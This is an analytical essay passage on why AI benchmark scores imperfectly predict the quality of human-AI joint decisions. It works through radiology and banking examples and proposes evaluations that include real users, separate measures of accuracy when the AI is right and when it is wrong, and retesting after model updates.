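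Researchers have begun to test chatbots over several sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. They might also have checked its answers less, but competence ratings don't measure that.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed misinformation with an AI for a month. They did better while they had the AI's help, but their independent reasoning in the conversations didn't seem to improve. The share of the conversation they spent agreeing with the AI rose from just over 20% to 28.5%. This may not show growing overreliance, because the first and last weeks did not differ significantly when compared directly, and the AI may have been right when people agreed with it.

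Repeated tests with real people are expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained a language model to imitate their participants. On new questions, the simulated users' accuracy with GPT-4o correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's accuracy on its own. For Llama, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. The simulation imitates people in their first session, so it would need data from experienced users to predict what happens later.

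### The case for trusting the benchmark

A higher benchmark score usually means better decisions. If *c* and *k* stay the same, each extra point of AI accuracy adds *c − k* points to joint accuracy, which is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 points with system A's initial values. A better AI therefore helps unless people's behaviour worsens enough to cancel the gain. The meta-analyses support this, since AI improved people's results more when it was better than they were.

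A defender of benchmarks could also say that the comparison of A and B counts people's mistakes against the AI. Anyone who copied system B would be right 90% of the time, which is better than every result in the table. This is a strong reply, because if an AI is more accurate than a person on the cases they face, and the person can't tell when it is wrong, giving the person the final decision usually makes decisions worse.

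But the 90% was measured on the test cases. Suppose B is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of images with dense tissue. If one test image in seven shows dense tissue, B scores 90%. In a hospital where 40% of images show dense tissue, B would be right on only 81% of them all (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60). If the radiologists simply copied B's answers, they would not be looking for the extra errors.

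Some errors also do more harm than others. Copying B gives 200 wrong decisions per 2,000 images, while radiologists working with A initially make 235. Suppose that a missed cancer does as much harm as 20 needless recalls, and that B misses 20 cancers while the radiologists with A miss ten. Measured in needless recalls, the total harm is then 180 + 20 × 20 = 580 for B and 225 + 10 × 20 = 425 for the radiologists with A. With other numbers B would be safer, so the hospital has to count missed cancers and needless recalls separately.

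When several organizations copy the same AI, they also all repeat its errors. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they copy the same AI, all five will reject one in ten. Real banks' errors already overlap to some extent, but a shared system makes the overlap much larger.

The last reply is that AI systems are becoming so accurate that few errors remain for people to catch. The leading models now score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. If an AI is right on 96% of a user's cases, the difference between catching all of its errors and catching none is only four percentage points. That is an improvement on system A, where the difference is 15 points.

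When an AI is right 96% of the time, rejecting its good advice becomes a larger risk than accepting its bad advice. A person who rejects 5% of the correct advice loses 4.8 percentage points of accuracy, while a person who accepts all of the AI's errors loses at most 4. Two systems that score 96% and 97% on a benchmark could therefore easily rank in the opposite order once people use them.

High scores also don't guarantee good results when people have to describe their own problem. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in barely a third. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, but a benchmark of complete, well-written questions can't test that.

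### What a benchmark predicts and what an evaluation needs to add

A benchmark score is a good estimate of how accurate decisions will be if people copy the AI on cases like those in the test. It also indicates roughly how many errors people will have to catch. A large difference in scores is reasonable evidence about which of two systems will help more, as it was for GPT-4o and Llama. A difference of a few points is much weaker evidence, because how people use a system can easily have a larger effect on their decisions.

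To predict decision quality, an evaluation has to include the people who will use the system. They should judge a set of the hospital's own cases without the AI and a similar set with it, in the software they will use. The evaluators should also test the AI alone on the same cases. They can then see whether the AI helps people, and whether people using it do better or worse than they would by copying its answers.

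The evaluation should also report *c* and *k* separately, which requires enough wrong advice to measure *k*. Evaluators could use a test set with extra AI errors, then weight *c* and *k* by how often the AI is normally right and wrong. Suppose radiologists on such a set are correct on 94% of images when the AI is right (*c*) and 40% when it is wrong (*k*), and the AI is normally right on 95% of images. The estimated joint accuracy is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 91.3%. This estimate may be slightly too high, because people are likely to be more alert when errors are common.

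If joint accuracy is no higher than unaided accuracy, the AI isn't necessarily useless. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the system may be giving good advice in an unhelpful way. A low *c* would support that explanation, and the developer could try a different display before retraining the model.

One session also isn't enough to measure the habituation and skilling effects, so the evaluators should repeat the test after several months with both new and experienced users, and have some of the experienced users work without the AI.

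The question comes up again with each update. A developer can easily calculate the compatibility score by running the old and new versions on the same test cases, and can tell users which kinds of cases the new version now gets wrong. If the new version makes many new errors, the hospital should repeat the test with experienced users before installing it, because their knowledge of the old version could mislead them.
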